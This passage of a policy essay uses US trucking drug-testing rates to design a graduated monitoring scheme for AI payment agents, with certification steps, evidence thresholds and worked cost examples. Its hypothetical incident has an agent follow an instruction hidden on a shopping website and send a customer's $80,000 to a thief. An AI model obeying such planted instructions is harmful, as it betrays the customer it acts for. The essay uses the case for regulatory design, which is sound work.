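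The drug-testing rate for truck drivers has gone both up and down. FMCSA's *Annual Random Controlled Substances Testing Percentage Rate for Calendar Year 2016* (2015) lowered it to 25% after positive rates of 0.9%, 0.6% and 0.7% in 2011, 2012 and 2013. The agency could have acted after two years, but it waited for a third to make sure the data were reliable. It estimated that the lower rate would save companies $50 million a year.

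The positive rate then rose to 1.0% in 2018, so FMCSA's *Annual Random Controlled Substances Testing Percentage Rate for Calendar Year 2020* (2019) raised the testing rate back to 50%, starting in January 2020. This increased the number of tests from about 1.05 million to 2.1 million a year and cost the industry an estimated $50 million to $70 million more. The drug testing rate for truck drivers was still 50% in 2026, and the alcohol testing rate was 10%, according to Jackson Lewis' *DOT Random Drug And Alcohol Testing Rates For 2026* (2026).

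Other transport industries have their own rates. The Federal Transit Administration's notice *Prevention of Alcohol Misuse and Prohibited Drug Use in Transit Operations* (2020) reports that the drug testing rate for transit workers fell to 25% in 2007 and returned to 50% for 2019. The rate for pipeline workers rose to 50% in 2025, according to TTNews' *FMCSA Retains Fleets' 50% Random Drug Testing Rate in 2025* (2025). Aviation's rate has stayed at 25%. Its violation rate in 2024 was 0.816%, according to the National Business Aviation Association's *DOT Drug and Alcohol Testing Rates Remain at Minimum Levels*.

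Under the trucking rule, companies know in advance what will trigger more tests. The rule also avoids needing monitoring to prove that monitoring is necessary, because testing at the lower rate still produces data. But the evidence affects only how many tests companies must give. Congress and the regulators accepted the danger of the work as a reason to test every company's drivers, whereas Canadian arbitrators generally required proof of a problem at the particular workplace. A US company whose own drivers never test positive must still double its tests if the industry's positive rate reaches 1.0%.

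Because the cutoff is sharp, a small difference in the estimated rate can be very expensive. The 95% confidence interval for the 2018 estimate ran from 0.9% to 1.1%, so the true rate may have been just below the cutoff. The estimate also came from a survey, and companies that ignored it may have had different results from those that answered. FMCSA's *Results from the 2018 Drug and Alcohol Testing Survey* (2019) reports that the agency sent forms to 4,480 companies and received usable data on random drug tests from 1,552.

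The cost estimates allow a rough check on the 1.0% threshold. Each extra test cost between $48 and $67, which is about $4,800 to $6,700 per additional positive test at a positive rate of 1.0%, and about $6,800 to $9,500 at 0.7%. If finding or deterring one drug user prevents $20,000 of harm, the extra tests save more than they cost at either rate, not counting drivers' loss of privacy, but if it prevents $3,000, they cost more than they save at both. The choice of 1.0% therefore depends on an estimate of the harm prevented, which the regulation does not give.

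A positive test is also an imperfect sign of danger. It shows that a drug was present above a cutoff, and traces of marijuana can remain long after the effects have worn off (Lockridge, *Marijuana and Trucking's Drug-Testing Dilemma*, 2026). The Justice Department loosened the classification of state-licensed medical marijuana in April 2026, but *DOT Stance Firm* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the DOT still does not accept it as an excuse for a positive test. If more drivers used it off duty, the positive rate could pass 1.0% and double the number of tests even if no more drivers were impaired at work. A rule for agents would have the same weakness if it counted every flagged purchase instead of only those that harmed someone.

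Giving an agency some discretion can help it correct for bad data. According to FRA's *Drug and Alcohol Testing* (2020), the Federal Railroad Administration may consider factors beyond the reported results before it lowers a testing rate. But discretion also gives companies less certainty, since an agency with enough of it can always find a reason to keep testing.

### A graduated scheme for payment agents

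A similar scheme for payment agents might have three steps. It is only an illustration, and its numbers come from the invented costs above.

| Step | Measure | Evidence needed | Who certifies it | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Event logs, reported totals and tests with hidden instructions, for all payment agents | Agents can move customers' money, and tests show that some can be misled | The legislature, after published tests | Three years |
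| 2 | Automated review of content, for one group of agents | At least three serious events in a year, and more than 1 per million tasks | An independent auditor | One year |
| 3 | Content logs, for the same group | More than 2.6 serious events per million tasks during at least six months at step 2 | The auditor, then a court or independent body | Six months |

A group consists of agents that run on the same model version and have similar tools and spending limits. A serious event is a payment of more than $10,000 outside the customer's instructions, including one that monitoring stopped. Leaving out stopped payments would make monitoring look unnecessary when it was working well.

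Step 1 can be justified with weaker evidence than the other steps because event logs are cheap in this example and nobody yet knows the rate of serious events. After three years, the legislature would have to vote again, using the totals companies had reported.

Companies would count their own events. Because an undercount could spare them the next monitoring step, an independent auditor would compare a sample of their reports with complaints to banks. For content logs, a court or independent body would also have to confirm that the evidence met the threshold, since the regulator is asking for the data.

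Steps 2 and 3 use the best estimate of the rate and do not require 95% confidence that it is above the threshold. For a group that handles 10 million tasks a year, showing with 95% confidence that the rate exceeds one event per million would take 16 serious events, which could cost customers $800,000. Acting on the best estimate would take 11. The trucking rule also uses the best estimate when it raises the testing rate.

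The lower standard will sometimes lead the regulator to impose automated review on agents that do not need it. In a group with 2 million tasks a year and a true rate of 0.5 events per million, three or more events would occur by chance about one year in 12. That error rate seems tolerable for a measure that lasts a year and keeps only flagged content, but a legislature that valued privacy more highly could require five events instead of three.

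Before moving up a step, the regulator would have to consider milder remedies. The company might fix the fault, lower the agent's spending limit or ask customers to confirm payments to new recipients. Confirming takes a few seconds and could prevent many of the worst losses without anyone reading a customer's messages. An arbitrator in a case cited in *Irving* similarly said that the problem must be one that "cannot be addressed by less invasive means".

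When step 2 or 3 expired, the regulator could renew it only by citing a new serious event or a failed test from the current period. Another arbitrator quoted in *Irving* suggested that random drug tests might be necessary "for a time" if drug use at a dangerous workplace were out of control. An order to log content should similarly last only as long as the evidence supports it. A new version of the agent would stay at the same step until the company had repeated the tests.

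### One incident

Suppose a group of payment agents is at step 1 and handles 2 million tasks a year. In March, an agent follows an instruction hidden on a shopping website and sends $80,000 of a customer's savings to a thief. Many newspapers report the theft, and several legislators demand content logs for every payment agent.

Under the scheme, one event in 2 million tasks is not enough for step 2. The regulator would instead copy the hidden instruction onto a test website and send agents there on behalf of invented customers. If 30 of 1,000 agents obeyed the instruction, the regulator would have reasonable suspicion about agents with this model and these tools. It could order the company to fix the fault and, if the tests left the cause unclear, to keep content logs for the affected agents for 60 days.

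After the repair, the company runs another 1,000 tests and none fails. By the rule of three, the failure rate for this trick is now below 0.3%, down from 3%. This is good evidence that the repair worked, but weak evidence about untested tricks. The agents would stay at step 1, and the regulator would add the trick to the tests for every other group.

The scheme works less well for larger incidents. If the same instruction emptied 5,000 accounts in an afternoon, it would make no sense to wait for an auditor to certify the count. The law would need an emergency power to suspend the affected agents immediately, with a review by a court or independent body within a few days. Suspension may be faster than logging, and it may also be less intrusive because it inconveniences an agent's users but doesn't expose anyone's messages.

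### One quiet year

Now suppose the group had three serious events in one year, or 1.5 per million tasks, and the regulator moved it to step 2. The company has since repaired the agents, and a year has passed with no serious events or failed tests. The order is due to expire.

The quiet year does not prove that the repair worked. Even if the company noticed every serious event, two million clean tasks rule out only rates above 1.5 per million. If half of all serious events go unnoticed, a group as dangerous as before would have a 22% chance of a year this quiet. By the trucking rule's standard, the regulator should wait for a second year.

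But waiting also costs money. Suppose the regulator had thought there was an even chance that the repair would work. After the quiet year, the chance that the danger remains falls to about 18%. If it does remain, another year of automated review would prevent about $15,000 more harm than event logs alone (10% of three events at $50,000 each). The expected benefit is therefore 18% of $15,000, or about $2,700. The review would cost an extra $10,000, or half a cent for each of 2 million tasks, so the regulator should let the requirement expire.

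Another year of monitoring would be worth its cost only if the regulator were at least two-thirds sure that the danger remained. If the average loss were $500,000 instead, the expected benefit of another year would rise to about $27,000, and a legislature might sensibly require two quiet years for agents that can make payments of that size.
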